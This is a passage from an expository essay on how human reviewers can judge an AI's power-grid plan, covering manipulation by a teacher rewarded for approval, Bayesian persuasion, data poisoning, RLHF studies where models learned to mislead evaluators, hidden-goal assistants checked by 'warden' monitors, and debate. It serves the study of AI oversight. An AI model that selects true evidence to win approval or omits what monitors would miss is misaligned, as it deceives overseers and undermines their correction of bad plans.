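Suppose the operator has sealed 20 disturbances in this way. For each one, the engineers see the readings from just before the fault and write down whether they think the grid survived. They write down what they think the AI predicted only after that, so that they don't just copy one answer from the other.

In 12 of the 20, voltage and Q lead to the same prediction, so those cases can't show whether Q adds anything. In the other eight, one of the two measures must be right and the other wrong. The invented results for those eight might look like this:

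| | Same answer as the AI | Right about the grid |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, using Q | | 7 of 8 |
| Voltage alone | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Engineer A | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Engineer B | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Engineer A has learned Q, and it has worked well for her. Engineer B still thinks mostly about voltage and needs more lessons. If Q and voltage were equally good, Q would do better than voltage in at least seven of the eight cases about 3.5% of the time, so this result is fair but not overwhelming evidence for Q.

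If the AI had been right about only three of the eight cases, Engineer A's agreement score would have been just as high, but she would have been right about the grid in only two or four of them. More teaching would not have helped, because the fault would have been in Q. An examiner who ran only the agreement test would still have passed her and recommended that she vote on the plan.

The plan is to switch out a transmission line, but nearly every disturbance in these records happened with the line connected. Q could predict all of them correctly and still be wrong about what happens with the line disconnected. Choosing different cases from the records can't solve this problem.

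### When the outcome comes late or only once

The engineers have to vote before the winter that would show whether they were right, but they can still test other predictions that follow from Q. Davies and Sankar explain why this can work. A farmer who knows that two fertilizers both supply nitrogen can learn about both from one trial, because he can use the concept to relate their effects. Similarly, if Q measures how well the grid settles after a fault, it might also predict how quickly small disturbances die away, and those happen every week. The engineers may also find test cases in days when the line was out for maintenance, or in similar grids that other operators have run without such a line. They should write down their predictions for these cases before anyone looks up the results.

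An independently checked simulator and a reversible trial in October could add more cases with the line switched out.

For a plan that takes 20 years, such as one for siting power stations, examiners could present decisions from the 1990s and hide the outcomes. An AI trained on published text has probably read about those outcomes, so the records would have to be private. The other option is to divide the plan into stages, each with a prediction that can be checked before the next stage begins, and approve one stage at a time.

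People may learn less than they expect from waiting for the final result. Suppose the engineers think the plan is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Severe faults are rare, so a sound plan would get through a winter without a blackout 95% of the time and a flawed one 80% of the time. After one winter without a blackout, the probability that the plan is sound rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. Ten such winters would raise it to about 85%, if conditions stayed the same.

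## Telling teaching from manipulation when the teacher gains from approval

When a plan's outcome comes too late for reviewers to correct a bad vote, they depend more on their lessons, so the teacher's incentives matter more. An AI can gain from approval without wanting anything. If its developers reward it in training whenever reviewers approve a plan, it will tend to teach in whatever way makes them approve.

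A teacher that gains from approval might lie, but one that says only true things is harder to deal with. Suppose the grid system teaches the engineers about Q with forty real disturbances and describes each one accurately, but it chose those forty because engineers who study them usually approve its plan. Philosophers would disagree about whether this is manipulation because they define manipulation differently.

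### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that its targets are not aware of and could not easily discover. By their account, the AI manipulates the engineers if they think they are seeing a fair sample, but not if it tells them how it chose the cases, even if they see the same cases and vote the same way.

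Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that people can recognize manipulation and still be subject to it. For example, an estate agent may bake cookies before a viewing, and the smell may sway buyers even if they know why it's there. He also worries that if exposing manipulation is enough to end it, its targets become responsible for preventing it. An operator could then warn its engineers that the AI benefits from their approval and consider the problem solved. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats secrecy as a common but not a necessary feature of manipulation, and also considers whether the outcome favours the AI, its designers or a third party.

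A second account is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The AI's lessons don't do that, because the engineers compare cases, draw conclusions and can explain their votes. The better they reason from a slanted sample, the more reliably they reach the conclusion it favours. Klenk points out that a looser version of the account, which counts any influence people don't consciously think through, would include ordinary testimony, since we often accept it because the speaker seems credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) notes that even accurate information might manipulate people through the choice of what to include.

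The philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation comes closer to the AI's case. He said that to manipulate someone is to try to make their mental states fall short of an ideal, for example by drawing too much attention to something less important. A teacher who dwells on mild evenings does this. But Noggle's account depends on what the manipulator is trying to do, and it is unclear whether an AI has intentions.

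Klenk's own account avoids that difficulty. He thinks influence is manipulative when it aims at some effect but the method wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the other person. For an AI, this can depend on what the method is for rather than what the system intends. The forty disturbances are there to win approval, so showing them is manipulation, even though they are all real and even if the AI admits how it chose them.

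It would be manipulation even if the plan were good and the engineers reached the right decision from true evidence. The AI would have chosen its cases the same way for a bad plan, so the lessons would not have protected the engineers from approving one.

If Klenk is right, nobody can identify manipulation from the lessons alone, without finding out how the AI selected them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests judging an AI's intent by whether it reliably acts on its incentives to manipulate, which avoids making claims about its mind. The operator could train two copies of the teacher, one rewarded for approval and one not, and compare the lessons they give on the same plan. A large difference would be a bad sign, but a small one would be less informative because both copies might have picked up the same habits in earlier training.

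### How a truthful prosecutor wins 60% of cases

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much someone can gain by choosing which truths to uncover. In its example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts only if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows all this.

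Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also a share q of the innocent ones. When the result is incriminating, the judge calculates

P(guilty | incriminating result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

This is at least 0.5 as long as q is no more than 3/7. The prosecutor therefore designs the investigation so that q is exactly 3/7, and the share of defendants convicted is

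0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of the people the judge convicts are innocent. No other investigation could get the prosecutor more convictions, because if a judge reasons correctly, the probabilities of guilt she assigns average out to the true share of guilty defendants, which is 0.3. If she convicts a share c of all defendants and is at least 50% sure of guilt each time, then 0.5c cannot exceed 0.3, so c cannot exceed 0.6.

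An AI that chooses which lessons to give is in a similar position. Suppose it proposes 100 plans: 30 are sound, 40 would fail even on mild evenings, and 30 would fail only on frozen, windless ones. The engineers know these proportions and approve any plan that is at least 50% likely to be sound.

| What the lessons cover | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
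| No lessons | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Mild evenings only | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| All conditions | 30 | 0 | 100 |

An AI that gains from approval will teach only about mild evenings. Everything it teaches is true, and the engineers do learn from it, since they can now confidently reject 40 bad plans. But they make no more correct decisions than if they had rejected every plan without any lessons.

The engineers can partly protect themselves by demanding stronger evidence. By the same reasoning as for the judge, the share of plans the AI can get approved is at most 0.3 divided by the probability of soundness that the engineers require. If they require 90%, the AI can get about 33 plans in 100 approved, of which about three would be flawed. However, the engineers will also refuse many sound plans if the lessons leave them unsure. They could instead choose which conditions the lessons must cover, as if the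 judge had ordered the forensic tests. But before they have learned Q, they may not know that frozen, windless evenings matter.

A good track record gives the AI less reason to teach. If 60 of the 100 plans were sound, the engineers would approve all of them without lessons, so an AI that gained only from approval would do best to teach nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that a persuader can even reveal less when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned.

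Their model is also more favorable to the judge than reality in one respect, because the prosecutor cannot hide a result once he has it, and the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. An AI might look at the results first and then decide what to teach. Engineers who wrongly believed that the lessons on mild evenings covered all conditions would be confident in all 60 approved plans but right about only half.

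### Teaching and poisoning as one problem

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the data that a machine learning system learns from so that it reaches a conclusion that suits the attacker. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, showed that finding the best attack is the same mathematical problem as finding the best lesson:

choose D to minimise distance(θ̂, θ*) + effort(D), where θ̂ = Learner(D)

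D is the set of examples and θ̂ is what the learner concludes from it, as in machine teaching. For a teacher, the target θ* is the truth, and the effort is the time or trouble the lesson takes. For an attacker, θ* is whatever he wants the learner to believe, and the effort is how much he has to change the original data, since large changes are easier to notice.

Mei and Zhu tried this on records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The number falls by about 0.1 days a year, and their imaginary attacker wants to hide this warming trend. If he minimizes the sum of the squared changes, he spreads them across the century and changes no year by more than about five days. If he minimizes the total number of days changed, he alters a single year by about 170 days, which anyone checking the record would notice.

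This attacker falsifies data, but he may not need to. Zhu and colleagues describe teachers who can use only real examples, and others who can invent examples but must label them correctly. Either kind could be trying to teach something false. A teacher could hide the lake's warming by choosing which winters to show, without changing any numbers.

How clear, efficient or well suited to the learner a lesson is therefore tells us nothing about whether its target is true.

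The equivalence can help defenders too. Zhu and colleagues suggest working out the best attack in advance and directing human analysts to the data it would change. Similarly, a second system could work out which disturbances to show the engineers if the only goal were to win their approval. If the AI chose much the same disturbances, auditors should examine the ones it left out. The comparison is only as good as the second system's model of how engineers learn, and an AI with a sound plan might make a similar selection for innocent reasons.

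### What learners assume about a teacher

Learners tend to assume that a teacher has shown them what matters, so a teacher can mislead them by leaving things out. In 2011 the psychologist Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschool children a toy that did several things, such as squeak and play music. An adult acting as a teacher showed some of the children only the squeaker. Those children played with the toy for less time and discovered fewer of its other functions than children who saw the squeak happen apparently by accident. They also explored less than children whose teacher had to stop right after the demonstration.

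The interrupted lesson is informative because those children saw the same demonstration from the same teacher, but the teacher did not seem to have finished. A child who thinks a knowledgeable, helpful person has finished can reasonably conclude that there is little else to find. Engineers who take a polished course on Q may likewise conclude that there is little to find in conditions the course never mentions.

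Children can also notice when a teacher leaves something out. Hyowon Gweon and colleagues reported in 2014 that six- and seven-year-olds rated a teacher who demonstrated only one of a toy's four functions lower than a teacher who demonstrated the only function of a similar toy. When the teacher who had left out functions then demonstrated a new toy, the children explored it more widely.

But these children had played with the first toy before the lesson, so they knew what was missing. The engineers have no such knowledge of Q. To get some, they could spend a few days changing settings in a simulator before the AI teaches them anything, and write down whatever surprises them. They could then compare the lessons with that list. This would take time, and adults studying a power grid may not behave like children with toys. Still, a learner needn't be gullible to explore less, since anyone who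 trusted the teacher would have reason to stop looking.

### Evidence that AI systems persuade and mislead

Some experimental evidence suggests that rewarding approval can produce misleading answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models by a standard method, using rewards that stood in for human approval. People then had between three and ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training did not make the models more accurate, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

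The researchers had not asked for misleading answers, so this resembles Klenk's idea of indifference more than deliberate deception. The models were small and several generations old, and people with more time might have caught more errors. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the few users who rewarded manipulation while behaving well with everyone else. A check on average behaviour could easily miss that, and the most easily swayed member of a review panel might get different lessons from the other members.

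In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and that this may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

AI systems have also become more persuasive. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content could be as effective as human-written content at influencing people in experiments. By June, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

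Good reasons can persuade people, so persuasion is not necessarily manipulation. But in a large 2025 study of political conversations, Hackenburg's group found that the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Reviewers should therefore not treat being convinced by an AI as a sign that it taught them well.

### Safeguards on the teacher

The simplest safeguard is to use separate systems for planning and teaching, and to give the teacher the same reward whether the engineers approve or refuse. But if the teacher learns about Q from the planner, the planner can still influence the engineers by choosing what to pass on. The teacher therefore needs its own access to the grid's records and a simulator, which means doing much of the analysis twice.

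A stronger measure is to reward the teacher for how accurately the engineers later judge new cases. In the example of the 100 plans, this teacher would cover all conditions, because that raises the number of correct decisions from 70 to 100. Programs that chose pictures to improve people's later accuracy raised it by a few points, though they taught categories that people already understood. As in the engineers' own tests, the reward should depend on what happened on the grid and give proper weight to rare conditions. That uses up records that the operator also needs for those tests.

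A second AI could teach the case against the plan. Julian Michael and colleagues tested a similar setup in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where judges answered questions about a story they could not read in full. Judges were correct 74% of the time with a single expert, who argued for the right answer only half the time, and 84% of the time when two experts argued for opposite answers. With more skilled experts, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from a single expert, which suggests that relying on one very capable teacher is risky.

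Those experts could quote the story as evidence, but nobody has an agreed text about Q. A teacher whose job is to oppose every plan will also oppose the good ones, and may leave the engineers thinking that a question with a clear answer is evenly balanced. The engineers would also need more time for lessons.

Third-party warnings have the most direct evidence. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads a conversation and privately warns the user about possible manipulation but cannot block anything. In their experiment, 120 people discussed four decisions (on hiring, investment, file access and business strategy) with an AI assistant, which had a hidden goal in two of them.

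People made the choice that the hidden goal required 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some people would presumably have made that choice without any assistant, but the study had no such group for comparison. With a warden, the rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the decisions, but by only 19 in hiring, where the drop was not statistically significant. Giving the assistant information about a person's personality and knowledge did not reliably help it. That is mildly reassuring about tutors that keep a profile of each learner, but the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

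The warden also made people suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task it often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when the share of dishonest assistants is above

8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 20%

If choosing what a dishonest assistant wants is ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, the figure falls to about 2%. An operator should therefore consider how much worse a blackout would be than a missed improvement before deciding whether a warden is worthwhile.

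The warden can be less capable than the system it watches and still help. In simulations where other language models played the users, assistants with hidden goals achieved them 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the assistant. Wachowiak and colleagues see this as encouraging for the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers. But they had told the assistants to pursue a hidden goal in conversation, which may leave signs that a warden can recognize. A course of true lessons that never mentions frozen evenings might contain nothing suspicious. The warden would notice the omission only if it knew that those evenings matter.

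### If both teachers share the same bias

A second teacher adds much protection for the engineers only if its mistakes differ from the first teacher's. Suppose each teacher overlooks a plan's fatal flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it 4% of the time. But if 15% of flaws lie in a blind spot they share, both will overlook at least 15%, and the second teacher adds little. Engineers who assumed the mistakes were independent would expect far fewer undetected flaws than there are.

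The teachers could share a blind spot because they learned from the same records, which include very few freezing evenings. They could also share one if developers reward each of them for convincing the engineers, because neither would then have a reason to raise a point that engineers find hard to follow, even a decisive one. The two might argue fiercely about voltage and battery timing without mentioning the rural districts.

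Using systems from different companies should help, though perhaps less than it seems, since the companies may train them on much the same data. In Go, switching to a different type of neural network did not fix KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. If a warden shares an honest mistake with the teacher, it would find nothing wrong with the conversation.

The operator can measure part of the problem by giving both teachers plans with flaws that people already know about. If each teacher misses 20 of 100 flaws and their mistakes are independent, both should miss the same flaw about four times. If that happens 15 times, the teachers share a weakness, and the operator can see from those 15 plans what kind it is. This works only for flaws that people understand well enough to put in a plan. To find the others, the engineers need evidence from outside both systems, such as measurements from the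 grid.

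## Judging experts without being able to do their work

Measurements from the grid help only engineers who can interpret them. How much the engineers need to know depends on whether a person can judge specialist work without being able to do it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think people can. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialist field, from interactional expertise, mastery of the field's language and judgement without the ability to do its work.

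*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the idea to a dispute about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins concluded that a community has to do things to develop a language about them, but that one person can come to understand those things through talk alone. A lion cub that grew up among people and could converse would learn to recognize chairs, even though its knees don't bend the right way for sitting on them.

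In its boldest form, the claim is that someone who has only talked with practitioners could match them in any test that uses only language. Collins and Evans also think such a person's technical judgements can be as good as a practitioner's. But the understanding fades without regular contact with practitioners.

The boundary between interactional and contributory expertise is not always clear. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) found that Collins and Evans use the terms inconsistently. Collins and Evans themselves are unsure how to classify managers of technical projects, whose position is much like a reviewer's.

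### Passing as a physicist

In 1972, Collins first interviewed physicists who study gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he went to nearly all their conferences and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He could discuss the physics over dinner but couldn't do a calculation or help build a detector.

In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) tested what he had learned. A gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to Collins and to a second gravitational-wave physicist. Nine others in the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

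The test's rules helped Collins. *Expertise revisited I* acknowledges that the questioner could not set mathematical problems and did not ask personal questions, such as who had supervised a PhD. Someone also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Collins also took the test after nearly a decade of deep immersion, on top of more than 20 years of occasional contact.

His group used a similar game in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) to study color blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for reference. A judge with normal color vision or perfect pitch questioned two hidden people, one who had the same ability and one who was pretending to have it. According to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges could not tell color-blind people, who have heard others talk about color all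 their lives, from people with normal vision. Most people have spent little time with anyone who has perfect pitch, and judges could pick out those who were pretending to have it.

Collins reports the same pattern with sight, where blind people were much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, point out that the judges in that study wrote their own questions, so some pretenders may have faced harder ones. Some participants also played several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent. In a more controlled version, eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Other people judged the transcripts one at a time. Arsal and colleagues also found evidence that people acquire this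 kind of understanding through immersion.

### Passing as an expert and catching an expert's mistake

A reviewer has to notice when a specialist is wrong, but someone could pass as a specialist by repeating the field's mistakes along with its discoveries. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, objects that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass as a specialist. The physicist would at least know basic physics and mathematics and how to handle data.

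Collins took a second test in 2015 that bears on both objections, because this time he also marked answers. He and eight other people answered eight new questions. Markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, so the maximum total was 32. Each column shows the average totals that one group of markers gave.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | By 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | By 2 other social scientists | By Collins |
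|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The physicists marked the specialists eight points higher than the astronomers, and Collins marked them ten points higher. The social scientists who didn't know his work could hardly tell anyone apart. Collins could therefore recognize good answers as well as produce them, though the evidence comes from one man marking a handful of people.

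The astronomers' low scores are evidence against the Physics World objection, but they don't refute it, because a referee has time to read and calculate. When two physicists from other fields later marked the same answers, one scored the specialists seven points higher than the astronomers, and the other scored them only one point higher.

Collins also wrongly marked the specialists down on a question about which kinds of noise an underground detector would avoid. They disagreed with his view that the main problem was moving air, whose changing gravity pulls on the detector's mirrors. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground matter more. Collins learned this only after many inquiries.

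Collins had done better in 2000, when he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the American gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to about the level the planned 4-kilometre detectors needed, and that their extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the large detectors would depend on to increase the light inside them. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could introduce new noise, but considered this an engineering problem rather than a fundamental obstacle.

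This is a good example of an outsider finding a gap in an expert's argument, but Collins had based his case on the doubts of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. Collins knew enough to argue a practitioner's objection, but might not have thought of it himself. The gap also did not stop LIGO from detecting its first gravitational wave in 2015, after further upgrades.

Engineers learning about Q would have no equivalent of Spero, because the AI is the only practitioner. They would be learning the language of Q from the party whose plan they are reviewing. They do have an advantage over Collins, because they know power grids and can do calculations. If a few of them learned to work out Q from raw readings and test it on a simulator, they would have contributory expertise, and the other reviewers could learn by arguing with them.

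Besides overestimating their own understanding, reviewers can mistake someone else's fluency for knowledge. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) tested a language model that drew on ten fringe papers about gravitational waves. Asked whether anyone had detected the waves, the model replied that instruments had recorded real signals but that their physical nature differed from the standard interpretation. Experts marked this answer 2 and 1 out of 10, but it sounds careful, and a novice would find nothing in the wording to suggest a problem.

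Specialists sometimes judge a claim by who is making it. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber, whose earlier reports of gravitational waves had cost him most of his credibility, published a paper linking his signals to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider, the paper looked as if it might win a Nobel Prize. Collins asked around and found that no one else had read it. He says it takes years to learn whom to discount, and that this was the ability he most missed once he saw less of the physicists.

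### A novice facing two experts

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He described five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. All five work differently as evidence when the expert is an AI that no human can match.

A novice who can't follow the arguments may still notice which expert answers objections and which avoids them. Goldman accepted this as indirect evidence, but a novice who relies on it can mistake skill in debate for knowledge. An AI can produce a smooth reply to almost anything, so reviewers can learn very little from how smooth a reply is. They can still use arguments they can check step by step, as Collins did with power recycling, but they need lessons to do that.

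Agreement is evidence only if the other experts would have been less likely to agree had the first one been wrong. Suppose that a question has two equally likely answers and that each expert is right 80% of the time. If two experts work independently and agree, the probability that they are right is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%

If the second expert is a copy of the first and always gives the same answer, the probability stays at 80%, and adding more copies does not raise it. Goldman made a similar point about followers who believe whatever their leader says. Disagreement between copies is more useful than agreement, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong.

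Credentials depend on examiners who know the subject. People can examine an AI on power engineering, and a good result is some evidence of general competence, but no one is qualified to certify that the AI understands Q.

Evidence about interests can be better for an AI than for a person, because its developers can disclose what they rewarded in training.

A track record keeps most of its value. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether a predicted eclipse happens. The AI could earn trust in the same way by predicting the grid's weekly disturbances. However, success in ordinary weeks is weak evidence about a plan unlike any the operator has tried. The record also applies only to the version of the AI that made the predictions, so the operator would need to start a new one after a major update.

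### Judging answers beyond one's competence

Someone who can't judge an AI's answers could accept them all, and doing better than that is surprisingly hard. In *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Without help, they got 55% right. After questioning GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always correct, they got 71% right. GPT-3.5 got 75% when asked directly, so the participants would have done better by accepting its answer every time.

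Each person had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. People got 72 of these 192 questions right, fewer than the roughly 96 they would have got by tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies, so they overcame its mistake on about a fifth of the 192 questions. People would find fewer contradictions in a model that was consistently wrong.

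Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

In a second study, participants had more time and could use outside evidence. Each of the 106 freelancers researched 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The freelancers' final accuracy was 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

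The paper also reanalysed the more hopeful results of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had beaten their AI assistant. On factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had talked with the assistant for more than one turn. Participants may have beaten the assistant by answering the questions they already knew and copying its answers to the rest, which would stop working once the AI knew everything they did. The paper cites a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues that supports this explanation. People and AI together usually beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

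These models date from 2023, and specialists could have answered all the questions. But the results suggest that reviewers contribute most when they know something the AI doesn't, and that general caution does little to make up for lacking that knowledge.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the heart isn't the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to combine such judgements to estimate how often an AI is right, even if nobody knows the right answers.

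Suppose an AI attributes each of several hundred past disturbances to one of four causes, and the operator has one specialist for each cause. For each disturbance, the operator picks a specialist at random and asks whether their cause was responsible. When the specialist says no, an AI that is wrong has one chance in three of having named the cause that the specialist excluded. Its accuracy is therefore about

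accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

where K is the number of possible answers and q is the share of these cases in which the AI did not name the excluded cause. If specialists say no in 300 cases and the AI named the excluded cause in 20 of them, q is 280/300 and the accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2, or 80%. (When a specialist says yes, the operator has the right answer and can use it directly.)

An exclusion carries less information than a right answer, so the method needs more cases. To be as precise as one based on n right answers, it needs

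n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy)

exclusions. That is 3.5 times as many in this example, but with 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20% it would be 71 times as many.

When Yin and colleagues had a model classify medical abstracts, they estimated its accuracy at 68.8% from exclusions, close to the 70.4% they calculated from right answers. On a small set of Japanese company reports from 16 industries, exclusions gave 10.8%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, and right answers gave 19.4%. The researchers generated the exclusions from answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the tests left out the mistakes and doubts that real specialists might have.

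The method measures average accuracy, not whether a particular plan is sound. It also assumes that the right answer is on the list. If the grid failed because of an interaction outside all four specialists' fields, each could correctly rule out their own causes without anyone finding the real one.

### How much depth each decision needs

Rejecting a plan can take very little expertise, because one unacceptable consequence is enough. A hospital manager can reject a plan that would leave the hospital without power for six hours, even if she has never heard of Q. But she needs a forecast that includes the outage, and a reviewer who knows more may have to press the AI for one. She may also know something the AI doesn't, such as how long the hospital's generators really last.

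Choosing between two plans takes more expertise, because reviewers have to understand the point on which the plans differ, though they can ignore what the plans share. If one plan keeps the transmission line in service and the other switches it out, reviewers need to know enough about Q to ask when the line matters and to recognize an evasive answer. Interactional expertise of the kind Collins showed in his argument with Barish is probably enough, as long as someone who works with Q independently of the AI can supply the objections.

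To confirm that a plan will work, people have to rule out every serious way it could fail, including ways that nobody has listed. Somebody has to run simulations, take measurements and look for failures, which takes contributory expertise. Even Barish, who had spent years on the physics, could not rule out new noise before the full detectors ran. Reviewers without that expertise could still approve a small trial that the operator can reverse, because they would only have to judge whether the worst it might do is acceptable.

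## How scientific communities came to accept new frameworks

Whole sciences have faced the problem that Q poses for the grid engineers. Geologists in 1912 had no concept of a moving plate, and in 1915 almost no physicist thought of gravity as the curvature of space and time, yet both ideas are now in textbooks. These cases are evidence of how groups of experts absorb new ideas, but the ideas came from other people rather than an AI, and nobody had to approve them by a deadline like the first frost.

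### Kuhn and his critics

Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of these changes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a set of shared achievements that shows them which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. When too many results fail to fit, some scientists adopt a rival paradigm. Kuhn called rival paradigms incommensurable because their supporters use the same words with different meanings and apply different standards. For example, mass can turn into energy in Einstein's physics but not in Newton's. Kuhn thought no neutral argument could force anyone to switch, so he compared the change to a conversion.

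If Kuhn was right about that, teaching engineers about Q would be more like recruiting them than informing them. His critics replied that scientists had changed their minds for reasons they could state. The philosopher Imre Lakatos complained that Kuhn had reduced scientific change to mob psychology. In a 1973 lecture, Kuhn said that scientists on both sides want theories to be accurate, consistent, broad, simple and fruitful, but disagree about how to apply these standards and which matter most. This position is much closer to his critics', since people who weigh the same reasons differently can still argue about them.

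Kuhn later wrote, in 1983, that people can learn a term that they cannot translate, a distinction that matters more for reviewers. A historian can learn to use the word phlogiston as eighteenth-century chemists did, for the substance they thought burning things gave off, even though no modern term means the same thing. Teaching a plan's concepts differs from compressing the plan into familiar ones in much the same way. The historian can learn the word without believing in phlogiston, and an engineer could likewise learn to use Q and then conclude that it is wrong.

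### Whether opponents have to die

Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, was more pessimistic than Kuhn. He wrote in his autobiography that new truths gain acceptance because their opponents die and younger people grow up used to them. If that were generally true, teaching experienced reviewers new concepts would achieve little.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's idea in 1978 by recording when 67 British scientists, all working when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, accepted that species evolve. Those who had accepted it by 1869 were about 40 on average when the book came out, and those who still rejected it were about 48. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation in when scientists accepted evolution. Many accepted it without being convinced by natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how species evolve. Peter Messeri reported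 in 1988 that older geologists tended to adopt plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, the opposite of what Planck would have expected.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died prematurely with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published much less in those subfields. People who had never worked with them published more, by 8.6% on average in the team's earlier working paper. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their articles became highly cited.

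This supports Planck only in part. The study counted articles, not beliefs, so it cannot show that anyone had been wrong or had refused to listen. It suggests that outsiders hold back while a dominant figure is alive. Junior engineers on a review panel could similarly hold back if they don't want to contradict the chief engineer. A simple precaution is for everyone to write down a verdict before the chief engineer gives one.

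### Continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to coastlines that fit together and to matching rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic. Most geologists, especially in the United States, were not persuaded. Wegener could not identify a plausible force that could push a continent through solid rock, and geologists could explain the fossils by supposing that land bridges had once connected the continents and since sunk. His theory was still out of favour when he died in 1930.

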